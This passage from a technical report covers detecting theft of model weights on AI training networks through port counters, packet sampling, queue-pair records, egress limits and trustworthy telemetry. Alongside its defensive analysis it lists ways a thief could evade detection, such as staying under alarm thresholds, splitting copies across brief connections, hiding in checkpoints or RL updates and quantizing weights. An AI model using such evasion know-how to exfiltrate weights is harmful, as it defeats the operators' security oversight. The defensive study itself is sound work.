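average bandwidth = total size of the messages in the window / (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

Here *t*₁ is the time of the first request and *t*₂ is the time of the last completion. The system reports a network problem only if both bandwidth drops by more than half compared with recent operations of the same kind and the unsent data on the card exceeds twice its previous maximum.

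Zhang and colleagues tested this rule in four situations. It raised no alarm during normal operation or when they stopped a job. When they sent competing traffic over the network, bandwidth fell and unsent data built up, and VCCL identified a network problem. When they overloaded the GPU instead, bandwidth also fell but no unsent data built up, so VCCL correctly ruled out the network. They report that the monitor put a moderate load on the processor and used negligible memory.

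A large copy could take bandwidth from training, like the competing traffic in the third test. VCCL wouldn't record the copy unless the thief's program used VCCL, but it might record when training lost bandwidth. A copy that took less than half the bandwidth would stay below the threshold. An alarm would give only a time and a port, so an investigator would still need counters or packet samples to find the cause.

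### Data processing units

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. It can measure traffic without relying on software on the server, so an intruder who takes over the server doesn't automatically control the measurements. The main example here is NVIDIA's BlueField, whose telemetry software can export data in NetFlow, Prometheus and OpenTelemetry formats, according to NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation*.

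A DPU can measure only the traffic it handles, or the traffic of other cards that report to it. NVIDIA introduced a design called Scale-In in August 2026 (Albertson, *AI networking adds security*, 2026). It places a BlueField-4 DPU on the path between each server and storage, users and outside services, while ConnectX-9 cards carry the traffic between accelerators. The BlueField directly handles only 0.8 Tb/s of each server tray's 7.2 Tb/s of network capacity, or a ninth, and the other cards handle the remaining 6.4 Tb/s.

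A component called Astra extends the BlueField DPU's control to the ConnectX-9 network cards. The BlueField sets the rules and monitors telemetry, while the ConnectX-9 cards apply the rules to packets. If Astra works as described, a defender could monitor the compute fabric from outside the server's operating system without sending all the fabric's traffic through the DPU.

| Function | Status | Use in an investigation |
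|---|---|---|
| BlueField-3, at 400 Gb/s | Available since 2023 | Measures traffic on its own links |
| Telemetry export through DOCA | Documented in NVIDIA's development kit | Sends traffic records to a collector away from the server |
| BlueField-4, at 800 Gb/s | Part of the Vera Rubin design | Covers storage access and traffic leaving the server for the wider data center |
| Astra | Described in August 2026 without a release date | Would add telemetry from the compute fabric |
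| Sentry | Described in October 2026, for AI agents | Could preserve evidence of an agent's activity |

The date for BlueField-3 comes from CRN Asia's *Nvidia reveals BlueField-4 DPU, packed with 64-Core Grace CPU*, which reported that BlueField-4 would first appear in Vera Rubin systems in 2026. ServeTheHome reports from NVIDIA's Hot Chips 2026 talk that every Vera Rubin system includes a BlueField.

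Sentry comes closest to a security recorder. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as software on BlueField-4 that inspects an AI agent's requests, examines the memory of the environment where the agent runs, and keeps tamper-evident records. It could help if an agent tried to steal model weights. But NVIDIA designed it for agents' communications with models and tools, not for the gradients and weights that training servers exchange.

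The path that BlueField-4 already covers is still a good place to look for theft, but a defender would need Astra or measurements from the ConnectX cards to detect copying from one training server to another over the compute fabric.

### Matching a sampled packet to a job

Suppose leaf 1 samples a packet from A to D with destination queue pair 19,244. A defender needs records from both servers and the job scheduler to find the job that sent the packet. On Linux, an agent can list queue pairs and their processes with `rdma resource show qp`. In this example, the agent runs every five seconds.

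| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Packet sample | A's and D's IP addresses, destination queue pair 19,244 |
| Queue pair list from D | 19,244 belongs to process 48210; the other end is queue pair 7,731 |
| Queue pair list from A | 7,731 belongs to process 31077; the other end is queue pair 19,244 |
| Job records | Process 31077 belongs to job 5120; process 48210 belongs to no job |

The defender first uses D's IP address to find the right network card, because two cards in the same server can use the same queue pair number. The defender then finds the sending queue pair's number in D's list and the program that owns that queue pair in A's list. If Slurm is the scheduler and tracks processes with Linux control groups, the process's control group includes the job number.

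Process numbers also get reused, so the agent should save the job number with each list instead of looking it up later. NVIDIA's NetQ software already collects Slurm job data alongside measurements from switches, network cards and GPUs, but someone still has to supply the list that links a queue pair to a process.

The match also depends on time. If the collector receives the sample at 14:03:20.4, the packet probably passed during the previous second, because an sFlow agent can hold a sample that long. If the lists from 14:03:18 and 14:03:23, taken before and after that second, show the same process and the same remote queue pair, the match is good. If they differ, the card may have given the number to a new connection in the time between the lists, and the defender should set the sample aside or use a more detailed log.

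NTP is accurate enough for this match, since an error of a few tens of milliseconds is small compared with the one-second delay. Matching a packet to an individual request from SigmaTrace would require much more precise timing. SigmaTrace uses PTP to align its records from different servers. Recent Linux drivers also let software compare the clock in a ConnectX-5 or later card with the server's clock, according to NVIDIA's *Networking Linux Kernel Upstream Release Notes*. But more accurate server clocks wouldn't make that match possible, because the sFlow sample lacks the necessary timing information.

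Short connections are a bigger problem than clock error. A 22-second copy over one queue pair would appear in at least four lists. If the thief split the copy across 1,000 connections, one after another, each would last about 22 milliseconds, and only four or five would appear in the lists. An agent that logs every time a program creates or closes a queue pair would record all 1,000, because the operating system takes part in both steps.

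A log of queue pair changes would also be smaller than repeated full lists. In a 1,024-GPU example, Zhang and colleagues calculate 192 connections per network card, so a server with eight such cards would have about 1,500 queue pairs. At 100 bytes per entry, a full list every five seconds would take up 2.7 GB a day per server, or 33 TB a day for 12,500 servers. Training connections usually last for the whole job, so a log of changes would repeat far fewer entries. The defender has to keep the log for as long as the packet samples, and still needs an occasional full list in case the log missed a change.

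The log should include idle queue pairs as well. VCCL sets up a backup queue pair for each connection and switches to it when a link fails, after waiting about ten seconds in one test. An investigator who didn't know about the backup could mistake the resumed traffic for a new transfer.

In normal training, both ends of a connection usually belong to the same job. Here, a program in job 5120 sent data to a process on D that belonged to no job. This mismatch is a good reason to investigate, although storage services and administrators' tools can also run outside the scheduler. A thief could avoid the mismatch by running both programs in one ordinary job, but the scheduler would then record the account that submitted it.

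## Telling bulk data transfers from normal training traffic

A training job can send more data in a single step than a thief would need to copy the whole model. To recognize a copy, a defender has to know how much data the job normally moves, between which machines, and when.

### How much data training moves

In plain data-parallel training, each worker holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different data. At the end of each step, the workers add up their gradients with an all-reduce. Avesani and colleagues explain the ring method, which is widely used for large amounts of data. Each worker cuts its gradients into as many pieces as there are workers. The pieces travel around the ring while each worker adds its own values, until every worker holds the finished sum for one piece. The finished pieces then travel around the ring until every worker has all of them. A worker sends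 all but one of the pieces in each round, so:

data sent per worker = 2 × (*N* − 1) / *N* × *M*

Here *N* is the number of workers, not the sampling rate, and *M* is the size of the gradients. A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 GB of 16-bit gradients. With eight workers, each sends 245 GB per step. With a thousand, each sends almost 280 GB, about twice the size of the weights file, and receives the same amount. If a step takes ten seconds, each of the thousand workers sends 2.4 PB a day, and one stolen copy of the weights would add 0.006 percent to that.

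A model this large doesn't fit on one accelerator during training, so each worker is a group of accelerators that divide up the model and share the 280 GB. Dividing the model creates additional traffic. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several accelerators, which must combine their results several times per layer. This produces a huge amount of data, but operators usually keep it inside one server, so the fabric's counters don't include it. Pipeline parallelism gives each accelerator a few consecutive layers and passes the intermediate results to the next accelerator. In a small example by Avesani and colleagues, this moves about 50 MB forward and 50 MB back for each batch.

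Sharded training saves memory by giving each worker only a piece of the weights. The workers gather each layer's weights from one another before computing that layer and discard them afterward. They normally gather all the weights once on the forward pass and again on the backward pass, then sum the gradients so that each worker keeps only its own piece of the sum. Each worker sends about 140 GB in each of these three exchanges, for a total of about 420 GB per step, two thirds of which is weights.

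When workers are arranged in a ring, each sends only to its neighbor, so the neighbor receives nearly the whole model from it twice per step. Packet samples that match the current weights are therefore normal within such a job. Because training keeps changing the weights, fragments that match only last week's saved copy would need another explanation, such as a restart from that copy.

A thief who controls one of these workers could save the weights as they arrive without adding any traffic to the fabric. In plain data-parallel training, the worker already has all the weights.

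### Legitimate copies of the weights

Training jobs also copy the weights in bulk for ordinary reasons. They regularly save checkpoints so a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. The 16-bit weights of the 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB, but a checkpoint usually also includes more precise copies of the weights and the optimizer's running averages, which bring the total to 840 to 980 GB, or 12 to 14 bytes per parameter. Servers that load the model read the weights back from storage.

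Reinforcement learning (RL) copies model weights far more often. Inference servers generate answers, training servers use the scored answers to improve the weights, and the inference servers then need the new version. *WeightBridge* explains that modern systems typically have one training engine and several inference engines, and that the transfer may convert the weights to another format. A defender who has hashed only the stored file may therefore find no matches in a legitimate update.

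*FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system that sends about 260 GB of weights to six inference engines after every training step. An update takes 15 to 18 seconds, from the first send until the engines resume work. Most of that time goes to gathering, converting and loading the weights, since the network, Amazon's EFA, could deliver the data to one server in about 0.7 seconds. On a port counter, each update looks much like a theft because a complete model leaves the training servers in one direction within seconds.

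The traffic pattern of a weight transfer depends on the software. According to *fabric-lib* (2025), existing frameworks usually gather the weights on one training GPU and broadcast them from there, so one network card sends an unusual amount. In the paper's system, every training GPU writes its part directly into the memory of the inference GPUs. A plan made at the start sets which GPU will send which weights where, and in what order. A security team could save that plan and compare it with the traffic.

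| Movement | Data for a 70-billion-parameter model | Direction | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data-parallel training | 280 GB sent and received per worker | Balanced | Every step |
| Sharded training | 420 GB sent and received per worker | Balanced | Every step |
| Checkpoint | 840 to 980 GB, or 140 GB for the weights alone | Training servers to storage | At set intervals |
| Model loading | 140 GB per copy | Storage to servers | When a job or service starts |
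| RL weight update | 140 GB per inference engine | Training servers to inference servers | After a training step |

### Patterns in real training traffic

Training traffic is regular enough to predict. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, studied production jobs on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. For the five models they studied, communication took up at most 20 to 55 percent of each step. They also recorded one GPU's traffic during the training of a model with 145 billion parameters. The GPU alternated between sending and computing in a pattern that repeated for every small batch.

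Li and colleagues could calculate which GPUs would exchange data, and how much, from the model's design and the job's settings, without running the job. The results closely matched measurements for models with 39 billion to 145 billion parameters. A defender could subtract such a prediction from the port counters. With ten-second steps, a worker in the earlier example sends 8.4 TB in 300 seconds. If the prediction is accurate to within 1 percent, an unexplained 2 TB is obvious. Over a whole day, 1 percent is 24 TB, so the same 2 TB copied slowly would fall within the error.

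Traffic from mixture-of-experts models is harder to predict because the text determines which specialized parts of the model, called experts, process each token. Each token goes to a few experts, which may be on different servers. But Li and colleagues found that the first exchange in each layer determines the next three, since the results have to return to where the tokens came from.

Data rates are also stable most of the time. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) reports that real-world traces were in a steady state 98.82 percent of the time. *HyGra* (2026) finds that fluctuations typically occur at the start of training or during bursts. A copy is therefore harder to detect at the start of a job, when traffic is uneven, servers are opening new connections, and they may be loading the model from storage.

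*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works out which GPUs belong to the same job from RoCE flow records alone. It has run since October 2024 on a production platform whose customers don't reveal how they set up their jobs. The system first groups GPUs that exchange data. It then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, because traffic inside a server never reaches the switches. With one minute of records, it identified every job in the evaluation correctly.

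The method assumes that only GPUs in the same job exchange data. If someone copied a model from one job's server to another's, the system would put both jobs in one group. A defender could compare the groups with the scheduler's records and investigate any group that contains two jobs. However, Jiang and colleagues built the system to find slow jobs and did not test it on model theft.

### An experiment with bandwidth alarms

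In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested whether simple bandwidth alarms can distinguish training from inference. They wanted a way to verify compliance with an international agreement that lets companies run existing models but not train large new ones. Their measurements also show how bulk transfers stand out on a quiet network.

The researchers used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 GPUs, connected by a single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link without RDMA. A program on each server exported byte and packet counts to a database, which recorded them every 15 seconds. The researchers mostly looked at five-minute averages of about 20 readings each.

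The training workloads fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a smaller mixture-of-experts model, both with sharding. The inference workloads were an image generator, a video generator and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that answered text requests.

| Activity | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Training, either model | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Text inference | About 10 kB/s on average |
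| Image generation | Bursts of about 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with longer gaps between bursts |
| Loading a model before inference | Briefly above 1 MB/s |

In another graph in the study, training averages about 1 GB/s, still 100,000 times as much as text inference.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin set one alert at 1 MB/s and another at 2 GB in an hour. The rate alert could miss a burst that ended before the next reading, but the volume alert would catch it if the burst was large enough. They found volume alerts much more reliable than alerts on momentary rates. The alerts also caught a training method designed to communicate far less than usual.

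Loading a model caused a false alarm. The researchers suggest allowing rare bursts, judging traffic over longer periods, or loading models only from a trusted server that checks the weights first. Under a 1 MB/s limit with no exceptions, loading 140 GB of weights would take 39 hours.

For someone guarding a model, this false alarm is the most relevant result, because a thief's copy could raise the same alarm.

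The thresholds would be useless on a training fabric, where normal traffic is thousands of times higher than 1 MB/s. They suit inference clusters better, but the experiment ran its 70-billion-parameter model on a single server, so the link carried little more than requests and answers. Larger models in production run across many servers that constantly exchange intermediate results. An operator would have to apply the limit to traffic entering or leaving each group of servers, not to traffic between individual machines.

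The right threshold also depends on how the operator packages the output. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 GPUs, each producing 10,000 tokens a second, together need about 1.4 MB/s at two bytes per token. The same output would need 180 MB/s with the 250-byte wrapper that Cankaya assumes for each token.

The measurement method would also have to change on a RoCE network, where the program would need to read the network card's physical port counters. During training, it counted about 2 GB and 100,000 packets a second, or 20,000 bytes per packet, which is larger than any normal Ethernet packet. This suggests that it read its counts from the operating system, before the card split the data into packets.

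### Signals that separate a copy from training

A large byte count needs support from other evidence, and five signals are especially useful.

| Signal | Training exchanges | Legitimate copy of the weights | Suspicious copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Each server sends about as much as it receives | One way | One way |
| Regularity | Repeats every step | Repeats at known points in the job | Happens once, or at odd times |
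| Machines | Fixed groups within one job | Known storage, training and inference servers | A pair with no previous traffic or no job in common |
| Ports | Accelerator ports on the compute fabric | Storage ports, or the ports of known inference servers | A storage port sending to an unfamiliar server, or a gateway port |
| Timing | Throughout the job | Matches a checkpoint, start or update in the job's log | Matches nothing in the log |

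Port counters make it easy to check whether a server sends more than it receives. If server A normally sends 8.4 TB and receives 8.4 TB in 300 seconds, copying 1 TB off it in that time raises its sent total by only 12 percent, but the difference between its sent and received totals goes from almost nothing to 1 TB. The defender should compare totals for the whole server, because in a ring a server sends to one neighbor and receives from the other, so its traffic with each neighbor is one-way even during normal training.

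The traffic of mixture-of-experts models should balance too, although the amounts are harder to predict. When A sends tokens to D for processing, D sends the results back, and the two amounts match if both use the same number format. A thief could disguise a copy by sending the same amount of meaningless data in the other direction, but that would double the extra traffic.

The defender can use the regularity of training traffic only if readings are frequent enough to show individual training steps. A copy at full speed would fill the usual pauses between bursts. It may also slow the training steps, and the slowdown would appear in the job's log.

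Traffic between two machines that have not communicated before is usually the strongest signal inside the fabric, because the members of a training group rarely change. The defender should expect new pairs when a job starts, when the operator replaces a broken server, and when an RL system adds inference servers. In all three cases, the scheduler should have a record of the change.

Storage and gateway ports should have lower alarm thresholds because fewer kinds of legitimate traffic pass through them. A checkpoint should go from a training job to its usual storage servers. If one of those servers then sends the same amount of data to a machine that isn't starting a job, operators should investigate the second transfer.

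Timing is useful only if the training software logs its checkpoints and weight updates, preferably with their sizes and destinations. Sizes matter because a thief could copy the model during a scheduled checkpoint. If the log records a 1 TB checkpoint but the training servers sent 2 TB, the other 1 TB is unexplained.

The hardest case is a thief who adds a destination to an RL system's regular updates. The traffic's direction, regularity and timing would look normal. Only the list of receiving machines would be wrong, which the defender could detect by comparing it with the operator's approved list.

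### Investigating a 1 TB transfer

Suppose a company is training a model with 500 billion parameters on a RoCE fabric. The weights take up 1 TB at two bytes per parameter. At 03:14, an alarm reports that server A sent about 1 TB more than it received over 12 seconds. The receiver appears to be server D, which prepares training data and has a 10 Gb/s route out of the data center.

At 10 Gb/s, the file could leave in 13 minutes, so the security team should block D's outbound traffic first and then review the records. Data preparation can usually wait an hour, so a false alarm would do little harm.

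| Record | Finding | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Port counters | A's excess and the increase in D's received total are both about 1.015 TB | This is the right amount for 1 TB of data in full-size RoCEv2 packets |
| Packet samples | 301 samples from A to D, all writes | A sent D between 0.87 and 1.10 TB |
| Queue pair lists and scheduler | A's process belongs to an administrator's login session, and D's belongs to no job | The transfer was not part of training |
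| Training log | Checkpoints at 03:00 and 03:30, and no restart | No scheduled copy explains the transfer |
| Change records | No approved move of the model | The administrator has to explain it |
| D's outbound port | 2 GB sent between 03:14 and the block | At most 0.2 percent of the file left through this port |

The evidence is now seriously suspicious, but it doesn't yet justify an accusation, because the administrator may have copied a large dataset or made a backup without recording it, or someone may have stolen the account. The team should examine D's disks and memory to find out what arrived. It shouldn't restart D first, because the data might exist only in memory. It should also check whether D sent the data to another machine in the cluster, which could have a different route out of the cluster.

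If the 03:00 samples had shown traffic going to the usual storage server, and the log had recorded a checkpoint of the same size, the team could have ended the investigation within minutes.

### How the weights could leave

In this example, the model has only moved between two of the company's own servers. It could leave the data center through a gateway to the internet or another site, through the management network, over a wireless connection, or on a physical device that someone carries out.

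The gateway is usually the fastest network route out of the cluster. The out-of-band management network is slower, but administrators reach it through a separate connection, so a limit on the main gateway doesn't cover it. A thief with physical access could also attach a cellular modem to a server, which would take 44 hours to send 2 TB at 100 Mb/s. A single 28 TB hard drive could hold 14 copies of that data, and network limits wouldn't affect someone carrying it out. To prevent that, a company needs locked racks, disabled ports, an inventory of drives and searches at the door.

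Bandwidth limits are much easier to enforce at the cluster's exits than inside the fabric, because the exits have far fewer links and carry much less legitimate traffic. Inside the fabric, a limit low enough to stop a copy between two training servers would also stop training. A limit works without anyone having to recognize the weights, so encrypting the file doesn't help a thief. However, a thief can cut the transfer time by three quarters by reducing the weights from 16 bits to 4, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

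| Outbound limit | Time to send 2 TB | Time at 4 bits per weight (500 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 Mb/s | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 MB/s | 23 days | 6 days |
| 2 GB per hour | 42 days | 10 days |

The limit has to apply to the total traffic through all exits, or a thief could split the file among them. It also has to leave room for legitimate traffic. A site used only for training could have a very low limit, with a separate approval process for sending finished models elsewhere.

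A site that serves customers needs much more capacity. Cankaya estimates that a data center with 200,000 GPUs sends about 600 Gb/s of chatbot output. A thief who used 1 percent of that could remove 2 TB in 44 minutes. The operator can set a tighter limit further inside, between the GPU servers and the servers that package the answers. At two bytes per token, the same output is only 4.8 Gb/s there, so a thief using 1 percent would need about four days to remove 2 TB. If the thief took a much larger share, customers would notice missing or slow answers.

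### Outbound limits in practice

In a study of how to protect model weights, the research organization RAND (2024) points out that the files' size makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. A model's architecture is much easier to steal because an engineer can memorize it. RAND also argues that most uses of a model don't require unrestricted access to the full weights. The third of its five proposed security levels includes copy-resistant interfaces, which let programs use the weights but not copy them freely.

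Such interfaces would also help bandwidth monitoring, because fewer machines would have a legitimate reason to receive the whole model. They suit servers that only answer requests, but are harder to use for sharded training and RL because both routinely move complete sets of weights between machines.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricts the flow of data out of the environments where it stores model weights. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls these limits "preliminary egress bandwidth controls." If unusual bandwidth suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic describes the controls as experimental and expects that the limits will eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to remove the weights undetected, even for an attacker who has broken into its systems. Introducing the limits also forced the company to find out how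 data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

Anthropic doesn't give the size of the bandwidth limits or any test results, so an outsider can't calculate how long a theft would take. Its February 2026 risk report claims only that the controls make copying multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". The protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. According to ai.rud.is' commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report still lists the limits among ten controls. Anthropic removed caveats about six of the ten from the public version, and readers can't tell whether the bandwidth limits are one of those six.

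Anthropic described the limits in 2025 as a step toward air-gapped networks, which are disconnected from outside networks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work and planned to run some inference systems in isolation soon. It had put less effort into matching physical security for the prototypes. In the same update, it added physical security for data centers to its goals because it was building more of its own.

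## Whether the measurements can be trusted

The investigation of server A's 1 TB transfer combined port counters, packet samples, queue pair lists and job records. A fault or an intruder can make any of these records wrong. Different equipment produces them, so the defender can often check one against another.

### Who produces each record

| Part that is faulty or under an intruder's control | Records in doubt | Records that can check them |
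|---|---|---|
| Server software | Queue pair lists, traces, card counters read through the server | Counters and samples from the neighboring switch |
| Network card | The card's counters and GUID | Counters and samples from the neighboring switch |
| Switch | Its counters, samples and logs | Counters at the other ends of its cables |
| Subnet manager | Its log, address lists and partition records | Tables read directly from the devices, archived copies |
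| Collector | Stored readings and alarms | A second copy elsewhere, the totals still in the devices |

On InfiniBand, a collector can query a card over the fabric without going through the server's operating system. But NVIDIA notes that the answer may come from the device's hardware, firmware or software, so it is only as reliable as the part that supplied it. If the collector loses its history, the hardware totals still show how much data has passed since the last reset, but not when it passed.

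### Comparing the two ends of a link

Every cable has a port at each end, and each port keeps its own totals. The total received at leaf 1 should therefore match the total sent from A's card.

*CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely this holds on a large cloud provider's long-distance network. Over five-minute periods, the two ends differed by less than 4 percent on 95 percent of links, so the system treats two values as equal if they are within 5 percent. CrossCheck is designed to catch software faults that cause outages. A security team needs a tighter limit, because if A sends 10 GB per second, 4 percent of an hour's traffic is 1.4 TB.

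Much of the difference between readings from the two ends of a link comes from timing, which matters less over longer periods. Suppose A sends leaf 1 an average of 10 GB per second over an 800 Gb/s link, and the collector reads both ends every 30 seconds. If the clocks differ by 0.1 seconds, a full-speed burst can make the two readings differ by 10 GB. A tolerance of 5 percent of the 300 GB sent in that interval, or 15 GB, allows for this.

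If A's reported totals are 3 percent too low, the gap over 30 seconds is only 9 GB, so the readings still pass. The table shows the results for longer periods.

| Period | Data leaf 1 receives | Largest gap from timing | Gap if A's totals are 3 percent low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 300 GB | 10 GB | 9 GB |
| 5 minutes | 3 TB | 10 GB | 90 GB |
| 1 hour | 36 TB | 10 GB | 1.1 TB |
| 1 day | 864 TB | 10 GB | 26 TB |

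As long as the clocks don't drift further apart, only missing data accumulates from one interval to the next, so the defender should keep a running total of the gap as well as checking each interval. The tolerance should be a fixed number of gigabytes for timing, plus a small percentage for known differences in how the ports count.

A gap that keeps growing means that one of the records is wrong or that the two ends count different things. Differences in counting are common. Krentsel and colleagues found that traffic estimates from the sending machines were 2 percent below the routers' counters because some manufacturers' counters include packet headers. On RoCE, a tool that counts only payloads would read 1.5 percent below the port counter, a gap of 540 GB an hour in this example. A gap caused by different counting stays in proportion to the traffic and appears on every link with the same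 equipment. An easy test is to copy a file of known size and compare that size with the count at each end.

The defender should also check the error counters for packets damaged on the cable, and look for missing or repeated readings. Krentsel and colleagues describe a router bug that sent some telemetry messages twice. One of the two, at random, showed that no packets had arrived. A collector that accepted the zeros would have wrongly recorded the port as idle.

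If none of these causes explains the gap, a third measurement can help show which end is wrong. CrossCheck estimates each link's traffic in five ways: from the counter at each end, from the traffic on each router's other links, and from the senders' reported demand. It then looks for the value with the most support. In simulations of the provider's network, it raised no false alarms when up to 30 percent of counters read zero. The simulations covered random faults and faults that affected whole routers, but not an attacker who coordinated false readings across several devices.

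### Comparing what enters and leaves a switch

A switch should send out about as much data as it takes in. Krentsel and colleagues found that the two totals agreed within 0.21 percent on 95 percent of routers. The agreement is closer than for links because one device takes all the readings. Even this small percentage can be a lot of data. A 51.2 Tb/s switch at 10 percent load forwards 192 TB in five minutes, and 0.21 percent of that is about 400 GB.

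Dropped packets make the outgoing total smaller. NVIDIA's UFM manual lists counters for discards, partition violations, and packets that a switch received but couldn't forward, for example because it had no route to the address. These counters can quickly show whether drops explain a shortfall. Losing 1 TB would take about 240 million full-size packets, so a few thousand drops can't account for it. Multicast and port mirroring make the outgoing total larger, because the switch sends extra copies.

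In-network reduction is more complicated. *Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol (SHARP) Streaming-Aggregation Hardware Design and Evaluation* (Graham, Levi and colleagues, 2020) describes a tree of switches that combines data on the way up. The top switch then sends the result back down, and each switch copies it to everything below. Suppose eight servers on leaf 1 each contribute 1 GB to an operation that also includes servers on other leaves, each with 1 GB of its own.

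| Operation | Into leaf 1 | Out of leaf 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | 8 GB from servers, 1 GB from the spine | 1 GB to the spine, 8 GB to servers | None |
| Reduce, with the result going to a server on another leaf | 8 GB from servers | 1 GB to the spine | 7 GB less out |
| Broadcast from a server on another leaf | 1 GB from the spine | 8 GB to servers | 7 GB more out |

The traffic from an all-reduce balances only if the defender counts it in both directions. NVIDIA says that SHARP halves the amount of data transferred. This fits the arithmetic for large groups, because each server sends its gradients once with SHARP, compared with almost twice in a ring.

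An operator can find out which switches combine data by using ibdiagnet to save the SHARP trees and their counters, as NVIDIA documents. In NVIDIA's example, these counters cover packets, retries and discards but not bytes, so they can help explain an imbalance but not measure it exactly. Comparing the two ends of a cable still works because the switch combines the data after it arrives.

### Counter resets and restarts

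A counter that returns to zero between two readings can hide a transfer or produce a meaningless rate. For Ethernet equipment, McCloghrie and Kastenholz define a standard field that gives the time when a port's counters last lost continuity. If that time changes between two readings, the collector must discard the difference between them. It must also check how long the device has been running, because a restart can give the ports new index numbers, and the collector might then subtract one port's total from another's.

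Several ordinary InfiniBand tools can reset counters. According to NVIDIA, one ibdiagnet option resets the standard counters on the whole fabric. The perfquery program can also reset them, and NVIDIA's UFM telemetry software has a reset option that is off by default.

OpenSM's performance manager resets counters when they are about three-quarters full, according to OpenSM's guide. It also detects resets by other tools and adjusts for them. The guide warns that the manager loses data counts on fast links. At 800 Gb/s, a 32-bit data counter is three-quarters full after 0.13 seconds, but in the guide's sample configuration the manager reads the counters every 180 seconds. On some hardware, resetting the 32-bit counters apparently resets the 64-bit ones too, so the manager's resets could disrupt another tool's readings.

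A 64-bit data counter takes years to fill, so a reading lower than the last one almost certainly means the counter was reset. The new reading then gives the traffic since the reset, but the traffic between the last reading and the reset is missing. If the counter has already passed its old total by the next reading, the reset is hidden and the calculated increase is too small. The counter at the other end of the cable usually keeps counting, so comparing the two can reveal both problems.

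Krentsel and colleagues exclude intervals that contain a counter reset, which is reasonable for managing traffic. A security team should instead fill these intervals with readings from the other end of the link, because an 800 Gb/s port can carry a 1 TB model in the ten seconds between CrossCheck's counter readings. The team should also match each reset to a restart or an approved command.

### Protecting the records

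Phaal and Lavine's sFlow standard has no security mechanisms of its own. The switch sends samples unencrypted over UDP, which doesn't resend lost datagrams. Phaal and Lavine recommend using a separate, secure measurement network and having collectors check source addresses and sequence numbers.

The sequence numbers show how many datagrams and samples are missing. If datagrams 5,001, 5,002 and 5,005 arrive, two are missing. Each port's samples also have their own sequence numbers, so a jump from 900 to 912 means that 11 samples are missing. At a sampling rate of 1 in 800,000, those samples represent about 36 GB of traffic that the collector can't attribute to a destination.

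Counter readings have sequence numbers too. The switch must restart them when it resets the counters, so a restart in the numbering is another sign of a reset. Nokia's *sFlow counter polling architecture* describes the same restart when a configuration change breaks the continuity of the statistics. Unlike signatures, sequence numbers can't prove which device sent a datagram.

Other export methods offer more protection. Lin and Zhang recommend sending their proposed RoCEv2 flow records over DTLS, which encrypts UDP traffic and detects changes to it. gNMI can use TLS, the encryption that protects websites. DTLS and TLS protect records on the way to the collector but can't correct a false reading from the switch.

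An administrator who can log in to a switch may be able to change the sampling rate or turn off the export. Operators should limit these accounts and log every configuration change. On InfiniBand, a performance management key controls access to the counters. NVIDIA says operators can also use this key to restrict who resets the counters, and the company's management software can replace some other keys on a schedule.

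The people who manage the fabric should not be able to delete the only copy of its history. CrossCheck sends raw readings to its own database, separate from the system that controls the network, mainly so that one fault doesn't affect both. Krentsel and colleagues estimate that a network with about 10,000 ports produces roughly 10,000 readings a second. At 20 bytes each, that is 17 GB a day, so an operator can easily store a second copy under different accounts. The copy should contain the original totals and timestamps, because an investigator can't recheck a calculated rate without them.

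### Signed and attested measurements

Encryption in transit stops protecting a record once it reaches the collector. *Applying COSE Signatures for YANG Data Provenance* (Lopez, Pastor et al., 2026) proposes signing the data itself, so that anyone who later receives the record could check where it came from and whether it had changed, even after several systems had processed it. The method covers data that devices describe in YANG, a standard language for network settings and status, but sFlow samples use a different format.

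Attestation can provide evidence of which software took a reading. A trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip found in many servers, can record which software the machine started and sign that record. A trusted execution environment can run the monitoring program where the rest of the server can't alter it.

| Protection | Status in late 2026 | What it protects or shows |
|---|---|---|
| DTLS or TLS | Available on equipment that supports it | Records on the way to the collector |
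| TPMs and trusted execution environments | Available in servers, but the monitoring software has to use them | Which software took the readings |
| Signatures on YANG data | Internet-Draft, last updated October 27 | A record's origin, and any later changes |
| Physical taps for outside verifiers | Prototypes | Traffic, without relying on the operator's counters |

A valid signature doesn't show that a measurement is correct. If the router with the false-zero bug had signed its messages, the false zeros would have had valid signatures.

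Sarbakysh and Moskvin say an attestation has to support the claims that the monitoring covers every link between the machines and that nobody has tampered with the results. A TPM can help with the claim about tampering. The claim about coverage also requires someone to check the cabling, because monitoring software can't report traffic on a link it has no record of.

### Operators and outside verifiers

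A company defending its own cluster can usually assume that an intruder controls only part of it. If the intruder altered the records on server A, they would no longer match the totals at leaf 1. *Software-Defined Adversarial Trajectory Sampling* (2017) similarly assumes that few switches are malicious and working together, arguing that switches from different makers or countries are unlikely to collude. Buying from several makers also reduces the risk of a shared fault, but the cards and switches in an InfiniBand cluster often all come from NVIDIA.

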